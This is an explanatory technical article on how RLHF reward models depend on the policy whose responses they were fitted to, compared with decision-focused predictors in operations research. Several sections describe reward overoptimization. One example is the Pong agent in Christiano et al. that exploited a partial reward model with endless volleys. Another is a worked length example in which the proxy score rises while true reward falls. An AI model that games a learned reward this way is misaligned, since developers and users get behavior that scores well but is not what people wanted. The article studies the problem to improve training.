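# Learned Reward Models as Predictors Tied to the Policy They Were Fitted To

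## What are a reward model and a decision-focused predictor?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of behavior, most often a language model's response to a prompt, with a single number. Developers fit it to records of which responses people preferred, then use its scores in place of those people's judgments to train another model. A decision-focused predictor comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics used to plan routes, stock and schedules. It forecasts an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's travel times, and its designers train it to produce forecasts that lead to good plans, even if the forecasts themselves are poor. In both cases an optimizer acts on the model's output, which raises the question of whether that output is still meaningful when the optimizer changes.

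### Learning from preferences

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to the true score. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to grade. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent to maximize it. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

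An agent's policy is its rule for acting. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and training makes some responses more likely and others less likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Their pipeline is still the standard example.

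Training started with about 13,000 prompts for which hired labelers had written example answers. The team used ordinary supervised training on these examples to turn GPT-3 into a first policy. The team then took about 33,000 prompts, sampled four to nine responses to each from its models, and had a labeler rank them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred response and a less preferred one. The team trained the reward model on these pairs. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In this step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

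The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes replacing the layer that would produce the next word with one that outputs a single number at the end of the text. In InstructGPT, the reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy trained with it had 175 billion.

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes as simple and widely used. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

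$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88% of the time.

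Training picks the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of comparisons and $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the sum. If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the pair adds 0.31; one point behind, 1.31. Only the difference between two scores ever enters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score on its own has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

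The third stage does not maximize the score alone. Writing $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_0$ for the supervised policy it started from, the core of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the responses that the new policy generates, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily moving away from $\pi_0$ is penalized. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$ incurs a penalty of about $2.3\beta$, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3.

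Researchers give different reasons for using the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues include it to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the reason as "catastrophic forgetting", meaning the loss of abilities that the model had before. *Secrets of RLHF* lists the purpose of keeping the policy's responses close to the samples used to train the reward model, which suggests that the scores are less reliable further from those samples.

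The reward model is fitted to comparisons of responses from one policy, called the sampling policy, and then used to score responses from another. Ouyang and colleagues write that the second and third stages of InstructGPT's training can be repeated with new comparisons from the current best policy, but that in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with PPO. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise presents repetition as an option. Even with repetition, the policy changes between rounds of labeling, and in that time the reward model scores responses of a kind that no labeler has yet compared.

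Accuracy figures for reward models are easy to misread because they may not apply to responses from a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. That is a good result, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the responses came from the same source in training and testing, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the models would be on a policy's responses after PPO had made them unlike those in the training data.

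### Predicting in order to decide

Operations research also has a two-stage pipeline, called predict-then-optimize. For example, a delivery company does not know today's travel times, so a model predicts them from known features: the weather, the hour and the day of the week. A solver then finds the best route for the predicted times. Penn Today describes a system in Sierra Leone that forecasts how much of each medicine a clinic will need and then computes how best to share out the national stock. After a pilot in five districts, the researchers found that consumption of the allocated products had risen by 19% in the treated areas.

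The ordinary way to train the first stage is to make its predictions accurate and hope that good decisions follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed to grade the prediction by the decision it leads to. Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of allowed decisions, and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that the solver returns when someone feeds it $\hat c$. Their decision loss is

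$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat c) - \min_{w\in S} c^{\top} w.$$

The first term is the true cost of the chosen decision, and the second is the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge. The difference, which many authors call regret, is never negative, and it is zero whenever the solver picks a best decision, even if $\hat c$ is inaccurate. Squared error, $\lVert \hat c - c\rVert^2$, has no term for the decision.

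*Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), uses a small example to show that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. A knapsack has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. A model that predicts 1.5 and 3 has a squared error of 1 and picks the right item. A model that predicts 2.5 and 2 has the same squared error but picks the wrong item, for a loss of 0.5. A model that predicts 0.5 and 3 has a squared error of 4 but still picks the right item.

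A decision-focused predictor is trained on the decision loss or a substitute for it. Designers usually need a substitute because a slight change in a predicted cost mostly leaves the decision unchanged. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient is no use for training. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a smoother upper bound on the loss, convex in the prediction, and trained on that instead.

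They also illustrate how such training can affect predictions, using a traveler who chooses between two roads. The data are 20 observations of both roads' costs, which depend nonlinearly on a single feature, and each road's cost is predicted with a straight line. Least squares gives lines that fit the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so travelers take the wrong road when the feature falls between the predicted crossing and the true one. The lines trained on decisions "do not remotely approximate the data", as the authors put it, but they give the correct choice at all 20 points. Any other pair of lines that crosses in the same narrow interval, with the correct road cheaper on each side, would have the same decision loss on these points.

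It is reasonable to accept this because a straight line cannot follow a curve, so it must be wrong somewhere, and training on decisions puts the errors where they do no harm. Liu (2026) notes in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial with the same short title as the survey, that the approach can outperform ordinary prediction when the model class is too simple for the truth, but may learn more slowly when it is not. Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise found that the advantage generally grew as the model fitted the truth less well. But which errors are harmless depends on the decision problem.

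### Two routes

Liu's tutorial opens with a two-route network that illustrates this. Here is a version with numbers simple enough to work by hand. One route always costs 1. The other route's true cost is $x^2$, where $x$ is a positive, observable feature such as the amount of traffic. A predictor estimates that route's cost as $x$.

This predictor is inaccurate, giving 3 at $x = 3$ where the true value is 9. It still leads to the right decision for every positive $x$, because $x$ and $x^2$ both cross 1 at $x = 1$. Under both the predicted and the true values, the rival is the better route below that point and the fixed route is better above it. The decision loss is therefore zero, and checking only the decisions would not reveal the prediction error.

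Now suppose the fixed route costs 4. The rival route costs less only up to $x = 2$, since $2^2 = 4$, but its predicted cost stays below 4 until $x = 4$. Travelers with $x$ between 2 and 4 therefore choose the wrong route. At $x = 3$, a traveler compares a predicted cost of 3 with a known cost of 4 and takes the rival, which actually costs 9, or 5 more than the fixed route.

| $x$ | Predicted cost of rival | True cost of rival | Decision loss, fixed route costs 1 | Decision loss, fixed route costs 4 |
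|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 15.21 | 0 | 11.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor and the rival's true cost are the same in the last two columns, but the predictor was right only for the decision it was fitted to.

For comparison, an ordinary forecast might fit a straight line to $x^2$ by least squares, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 4. The line is $4x - 8/3$. With the fixed route at 1, it errs for $x$ between about 0.92 and 1, and its largest loss is about 0.16. With the fixed route at 4, it errs between about 1.67 and 2, and its largest loss is about 1.2. The decision-focused predictor does better in the first problem but loses nearly 12 near $x = 4$ in the second. The least-squares line makes some mistakes in both problems, but its losses grow much less when the problem changes because it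 was trained to match the costs themselves.

### The claim

For a reward model, changing the policy is the counterpart of raising the fixed cost. The prompts and the people whose preferences the scores are meant to capture may stay the same, but the responses to be scored are different, and errors that didn't matter among the old responses may now determine which response scores highest. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) takes a similar decision-focused view, measuring the correctness of a learned reward by how well a policy trained on it performs. It is unclear whether the similarity goes deeper, because the Bradley–Terry loss rewards correct prediction of choices and contains no decision problem.

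Christiano and colleagues tested reward models fitted only to comparisons collected at the start of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The labels were synthetic, computed from the game's true reward, so careless human judges cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attributed it to the change in the situations the agent encountered as it learned. They said the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training. The experiments used small networks and a handful of runs per game, so they suggest this mechanism but don't reliably measure the size of its effect.

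The general claim is that a reward model's scores are trustworthy only near the sampling policy. Scores are trustworthy if a higher score still goes with higher true reward, the quality that the labelers' choices were supposed to reveal. "Near" is harder to define. KL divergence is one way to measure the distance between policies, but the claim doesn't specify how far a policy can move before the scores become unreliable, or whether this happens gradually or suddenly.

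## Why would a score depend on the policy that produced the training data?

A score would not depend on the policy that produced the training data if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the reward model could give each response any score, and the developers had unlimited comparisons covering every response. Two teams could then collect comparisons from very different policies and still arrive at the same scores, up to a constant for each prompt.

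Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why by rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss. Fix a prompt. Write $p(y\succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $z$, and $p_r(y\succ z)=\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ for the share that the scores $r$ predict. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$L(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\{y,z\}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\succ z)\,\big\|\,p_r(y\succ z)\big)\Big],$$

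where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. The average runs over pairs of responses, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset. The KL term is zero when the predicted share equals the true one and positive otherwise. The sampling policy therefore affects the loss only through the weight on each pair. If one set of scores predicts every pair correctly, it minimizes the loss whatever the weights are.

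For example, suppose two thirds of people prefer $a$ to $b$ and two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$. Odds of two to one correspond to a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so $a$ has to score about 1.39 above $c$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 80% of people must then prefer $a$ to $c$. If they do, any mix of the three responses in the data leads to the same gaps. The labelers don't have to compare $a$ with $c$, because that gap is the sum of the other two, but some chain of comparisons must connect any two responses. No chain connects responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own constant. These constants don't matter, because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

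These conditions can fail when people's preferences don't fit any single set of scores, when the model or the data is too limited, or when the labels describe what a particular policy can do.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

Averaging the preferences of people who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle. If three people rank responses from best to worst as $c, a, b$, as $b, c, a$, and as $a, b, c$, then two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use an example of this kind in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The example needs only people who disagree, so it doesn't depend on whether individuals have cyclic preferences, which is an old dispute in psychology.

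No scores can put $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, so the fitted model has to compromise. Munos and colleagues work out what the compromise is. Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy, and suppose every response has its own adjustable score. Their Proposition 2 states that, for every response $y$ that $\mu$ can produce, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

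The left side is the real average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from $\mu$. The right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The derivative of the fitting objective with respect to the score of $y$ equals the probability of $y$ under $\mu$ times the difference between the two sides, and this derivative must be zero at the optimum. The fitted scores therefore predict each response's average win rate correctly, even if their predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

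Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity back to Ernst Zermelo and infer from it that one response scores above another exactly when its average win rate against the sampling policy is higher. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favors candidates that do well on average against the field, and here the sampling policy determines the field.

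In the cycle, if all three responses are sampled equally often, each has an average win rate of one half, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, so all the scores are equal. If the policy instead produces $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, each response is compared with $c$ most of the time. The average win rate of $b$, which usually beats $c$, rises to 0.57, while that of $a$, which usually loses to $c$, falls to 0.43. Solving the equations above, with the scores centered on zero, gives the second row of the table.

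| Sampling probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

When $c$ is common, $b$ scores about 0.54 above $a$, so the model predicts that 63% of people prefer $b$ to $a$, though only a third do. Moving the 0.6 from $c$ to $a$ puts $a$ about 0.27 above $b$. The people and the questions are the same in both cases, and only the frequency of each question changes.

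Training a policy on the scores can cause such a change by itself. Suppose the team starts from the policy in the second row and maximizes its scores with the KL penalty from the previous section, setting $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so it produces $b$ about 83% of the time and $a$ less than 1% of the time. If the team collected comparisons from this new policy, $a$, which the old scores ranked last, would have the highest average win rate, at 0.61, because it usually beats $b$.

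The frequencies may also reflect only how many ways there are to phrase an answer. Suppose a dataset contains five equally common responses: $a$, $b$ and three paraphrases of $c$ that people like equally well. The fitted scores are the same as in the second row, because the paraphrases together make up 60% of the samples. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that such near-duplicates can change the scores the standard method produces, and propose giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbors. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose how to measure closeness, and that the scores then depend on that choice.

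The cycle is a special case of Theorem 2 in Munos and colleagues. If the best-fitting scores for some sampling policy $\mu$ fail to reproduce people's preferences, then some other policy that can produce the same responses leads to different scores. The proof assumes the scores are wrong about how often $y$ beats $z$. It defines a new policy $\mu'$ that produces every response other than $z$ half as often as $\mu$ does and gives the freed probability to $z$. The average win rate of $y$ against $\mu'$ is then half its average win rate against $\mu$ plus half the chance that $y$ beats $z$. This holds for both the real win rates and those predicted by the old scores. The real and predicted win rates against $\mu$ are equal by Proposition 2, but the real and predicted chances that $y$ beats $z$ differ. The old scores therefore give the wrong average win rate for $y$ against $\mu'$, whereas scores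 fitted to $\mu'$ must give the right one.

The theorem as stated is slightly stronger than its printed proof supports. In the statement, the gap between $y$ and $z$ changes, while the proof establishes only that the gap between $y$ and some response changes. Either version implies that the scores depend on the sampling policy, but neither bounds the size of the effect. In the cycle, the effect is modest because the preferences are close to even. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, not the size of the majority. Doing so here would turn each two-thirds preference into a unanimous one. With sampling probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the gap between $b$ and $a$ would then grow from 0.54 to about 1.82, and the model would predict an 86% preference for the response that most people like less.

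Scores can also depend on the policy when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, 55% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 95% prefer $b$ to $c$, so that majority preference ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last. If $a$ and $b$ are equally common in the samples, the average win rate of $a$ is 0.55 regardless of how common $c$ is, while that of $b$ is 0.45 plus half the share of $c$. So $b$ scores above $a$ when $c$ makes up more than a fifth of the samples. If $c$ is a poor answer that an early policy gives often and a later one rarely gives, scores fitted to the early policy's responses put $b$ above $a$, against the majority, while scores fitted to the later policy's responses put $a$ first.

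A set of preferences avoids the problem if the Bradley–Terry model can represent it. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model can do so exactly when each response can be given a positive number so that the odds between any two responses are the ratio of their numbers. Multiplying the odds around any loop must then give 1. In the cycle, each step has odds of two to one, so the product is 8. In the 60–55–95 example, it is about 23.

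Pukdee and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment with preferences that fail the condition. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model, and trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each. With more data, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model but was still 6.6 points for the other, because even the best-fitting scores gave wrong probabilities for individual pairs in that set.

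Another way to remove the dependence is to stop scoring responses individually. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. If the model fits perfectly, its output is the true share of people who prefer the first response, which doesn't depend on how often the pair appeared in the training data. They then look for a policy whose responses no other policy's responses can beat on average. They acknowledge that a real preference model, with finite data and limited capacity, may still depend on where its data came from, but they expect the dependence to be much weaker.

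### Limited models and missing data

Even if a set of scores fits people's preferences perfectly, the reward model may be unable to represent those scores. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of other responses.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this the basis of their explanation of overoptimization. Let $L_\mu(\theta)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons from the sampling policy $\mu$, and $L_\pi(\theta)$ the loss on comparisons from the policy $\pi$ that training has reached. Let $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_\pi$ be the parameters that minimize each. Then, by definition,

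$$L_\pi(\theta_\mu) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

The developers want $\theta_\pi$, since they are now scoring responses from $\pi$, but comparisons from $\mu$ give them $\theta_\mu$. Collecting more comparisons from $\mu$ only brings the estimate closer to $\theta_\mu$, so it is a statistically inconsistent estimate of $\theta_\pi$. The error carries over to the gradient used to improve the policy. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the procedure may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

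The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because both sides could be equal. The argument also relies on the earlier assumption that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent. If it lay inside, and the data covered all responses, the true reward would minimize both losses and the shift from $\mu$ to $\pi$ would do no harm. Statisticians call this problem covariate shift under misspecification.

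A score can depend on the sampling policy even when preferences are not cyclic. Suppose answers have length 1, 2 or 3, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The reward model, however, can only multiply the length by a single number $\theta$. If the sampling policy produces the three lengths with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, most comparisons between answers of different lengths are between lengths 1 and 2, where the longer answer is better. With unlimited data, the best fit is $\theta \approx 0.35$. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the best fit is $\theta \approx -0.35$. The first reward model favors long answers and the second favors short ones, even though both were fitted to unlimited data that included every length.

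Optimizing the policy against the first of these, again with $\beta=0.1$, raises the share of the longest answers from 10% to about 88%. The average score rises from 0.57 to 1.00, while the average true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.12. A model that could give each length its own score would recover the true rewards from either dataset. Ackermann and colleagues propose keeping the limited model but refitting it with more weight on the comparisons the current policy would be likely to produce.

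In their formal comparison, optimizing against $\theta_\mu$ gives a worse policy than optimizing against $\theta_\pi$, but they measure the result with the scores from $\theta_\pi$. Those scores are also only an approximation to the human reward, and $\theta_\pi$ changes whenever the policy does. The argument shows that standard training uses an outdated target, but it doesn't show how much people would prefer the alternative.

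A restricted reward model can misrank two responses even when everyone prefers the same one. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. For some sets of responses and people, the best-fitting model of this kind gives the higher score to a response that everyone likes less. This cannot happen when each response has its own score, because a response that everyone prefers to another then also has the higher average win rate. When responses share parameters, the model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting many others better may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, but the linear design is realistic, since developers can build a reward model by freezing a language model and training just a final linear layer on its internal features. Hollender and Kraiczy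 have extended the result to richer classes of models.

Missing data cause a different problem. In the example with three lengths, the dataset contained long answers, but the model could not fit them along with everything else. If the dataset contained no long answers, the loss would have no term for them, so any score for them would fit equally well. The reward model would still score them, but the score would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. A more flexible model doesn't fix this and may extrapolate more wildly. Reweighting the old comparisons doesn't help either, because none of them include long answers. New comparisons help if they include the missing responses.

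Language models always formally satisfy the requirement that the sampling policy can produce every response because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, their final layer gives every possible text a probability above zero. In practice, the training data can still miss rare responses. The comparisons behind InstructGPT covered fewer than 300,000 responses, so a type of response that the sampling policy writes once in a million times would probably not appear among them. Reinforcement learning could nevertheless make it common if the reward model happened to score it highly.

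Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of coverage, called connectivity, that takes the model into account. For two reward models of the same type, they divide how much the models' score gaps differ on the training comparisons by how much their scores differ on the responses where the model will be used. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio across all such pairs. When it is near zero, two reward models can agree on almost all of the training comparisons and still disagree about the new responses, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. If the model class contains the true scores, the researchers' error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity.

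In synthetic tests, they varied the quality of the losing responses from very poor to nearly as good as the winners. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They then trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, labeled by a separate reward model.

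| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest accuracy. But connectivity is a coarse guide, because HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy. Both datasets also concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Because the datasets differ in their prompts and labels, the test does not isolate the effect of changing the policy that wrote the responses.

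### Labels that describe a policy

The labels so far have recorded which of two responses people prefer, and that preference does not depend on any policy. Some other labels are defined in terms of a particular policy, so a reward model can learn to predict them perfectly and still give the wrong answer for another policy.

The clearest case is the process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually produce the labels. They take a partial solution $c$, have a policy $\pi_1$ complete it many times, and count how many completions reach the correct answer. If 14 out of 16 do, the label is 0.875. The label estimates $q^{\pi_1}(c)$, the chance that $\pi_1$ succeeds from $c$.

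Users then often apply the model to a different policy $\pi_2$, for example to pick the most promising of several partial solutions and continue from it. If $r(c)$ is the model's score, Qiao and colleagues split its error into two parts:

$$r(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c) \;=\; \underbrace{r(c)-q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{prediction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy mismatch}}.$$

Better training and more data can reduce the prediction error but not the mismatch, which is a difference in ability between two policies. Suppose a strong policy succeeds from $c$ 87.5% of the time, a weak one succeeds 37.5% of the time, and a model fitted to the strong policy predicts 85%. The prediction error is −2.5 percentage points and the mismatch is 50. A perfect model of the strong policy would overestimate the weak policy's success rate by 50 points.

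To measure prediction error alone, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on visual mathematics problems and tested it against labels made the same way as its training labels. The errors were spread around zero on held-out problems from a familiar source and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. They then estimated success rates with a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy by generating 16 completions for each partial solution. Against these estimates, the reward model tended to overestimate the chance of success on familiar problems and, more strongly, on unfamiliar ones. The result on familiar problems is better evidence of mismatch, because on unfamiliar problems the type of problem changed as well as the policy, so some of the extra error probably comes from prediction.

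Overestimation can vary between partial solutions and so change their ranking, whereas a uniform overestimate would do little harm. Suppose a substitution gives a strong policy a 90% chance of finishing but a weak one only 20%, while a case-by-case approach gives the strong policy 70% and the weak one 60%. A process reward model trained on the strong policy's completions would give the substitution a higher score, which is right for the strong policy but wrong for the weak one. The tests by Qiao and colleagues establish an upward bias, which is compatible with such reversals but does not show how common they are. The mismatch disappears if the two policies have the same chance of success from every partial solution, or if the labels record something other than the chance of success, such as whether each step is mathematically valid.

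Pairwise comparisons can also have policies built into them. To save on human labor, developers sometimes take the winning response from a "good" generator and the losing response from a "bad" one. Pukdee and colleagues show that, if the two generators write independently of each other, the resulting data always fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

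where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the response under the good and the bad generator. A response that the good generator is ten times as likely to write scores about 2.3. Replacing either generator changes the scores, even though the model fits the data perfectly. The formula also rewards any habit that distinguishes the good generator, whether or not the habit is what makes its answers good.

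Human comparisons of incomplete behavior may also depend on a policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who compare short segments of an agent's behavior, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment not only by the sum of the rewards within it, as is usually assumed, but also by where it leads and how good the choices were. In one example, an agent loses a point for every step it takes. Two two-step segments both total −2, but one follows the best route, while the other wastes effort and will leave the agent 4 points worse off. Under the usual assumption, people would be indifferent between the two, but Knox and colleagues expect them to prefer the efficient one.

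If people judge in this way, the function that fits their choices is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is what it would collect after first taking action $a$. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. It depends on the optimal policy rather than the one that produced the segments, so changing the sampling policy leaves the target unchanged. Changing the environment may change the target, because a different action may become the best one even if the true reward is the same.

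Knox and colleagues prove that using the advantage as a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if the learned function is exact. It can even speed up learning, because the agent gets immediate feedback on how good each action is instead of waiting for distant consequences. But errors in the learned function can cause problems. For example, comparisons of equally long segments cannot reveal a constant added to every step. If the learned value of the best action is 0.1 instead of 0, an agent can collect 10 points by going in circles for 100 steps but only 0.5 by reaching its goal in five. If the value is −0.1, the agent has an incentive to end the task early, even when continuing would be better.

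To test this, Knox and colleagues carried out 1,080 training runs in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximized the learned function as a cumulative reward with one that took the action with the highest value at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether the largest total available from going in a loop was positive or negative correctly predicted which agent did better. The team could reduce the bias by including comparisons in which the task had already ended and every further step was worth zero, which gave the function a reference point. The preferences were synthetic, generated by the team's own model of human judgment, so the runs show what follows if people judge that way. The evidence that they do comes from earlier work by the same group, in which that model fitted human choices better than the usual one.

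The distinction between reward and advantage mostly disappears when labelers compare two complete responses to a prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so judging them by their consequences is the same as judging them by their total reward. In a conversation with several turns, however, a labeler may prefer a reply for where it is likely to lead. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually optimize each reply separately, so the training procedure is the same whether the score represents reward or advantage. The interpretation would matter if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation.

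## How close is the likeness to decision-focused predictors?

Developers fit reward models and decision-focused predictors by minimizing different losses. The Bradley–Terry loss measures how well an ordinary reward model predicts people's choices, which ties the model to a distribution of data. A decision-focused predictor is instead tied to an optimization problem, with its own allowed plans and objective, because the decision loss measures the quality of the plan that a solver makes.

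### One reward model, two losses

The earlier example of answers with three lengths shows how much the choice of loss can matter. There, only length 2 had any true reward, the score was $\theta$ times the length, and the Bradley–Terry fit was $\theta \approx 0.35$ when the sampling policy wrote lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. A decision-focused fit would instead pick the $\theta$ whose optimized policy earns the most true reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that policy's average true reward is

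$$\frac{0.45}{0.45\,e^{-\theta/\beta}+0.45+0.1\,e^{\theta/\beta}},$$

which is highest at $\theta \approx 0.75\beta$. For $\beta=0.1$, the decision-focused fit is therefore $\theta\approx 0.075$.

| | Bradley–Terry fit | Decision-focused fit for $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share preferring length 2 to length 1 (true share 73%) | 59% | 52% |
| Average true reward at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.12 | 0.51 |
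| Average true reward at $\beta=0.05$ | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| Average true reward at $\beta=0.02$ | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

The sampling policy already averages 0.45. The decision-focused model predicts people's choices less well than the Bradley–Terry model but improves the policy at the penalty it was fitted to. Halving the penalty removes the gain, and at $\beta=0.02$ the policy ends up far worse than it started. Refitting $\theta$ for the new penalty would bring the reward back to 0.51. The Bradley–Terry model does badly at all three penalties, even where optimization is weakest, because nothing in its training kept its errors away from the answers the policy would come to favor.

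Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this kind of gap objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions and uses the predictions to choose actions. Researchers usually train the predictions for accuracy, although they want high reward on the task. The same problem led operations researchers to decision-focused learning, so in this respect an ordinary reward model resembles the older predictors that decision-focused ones were meant to replace.

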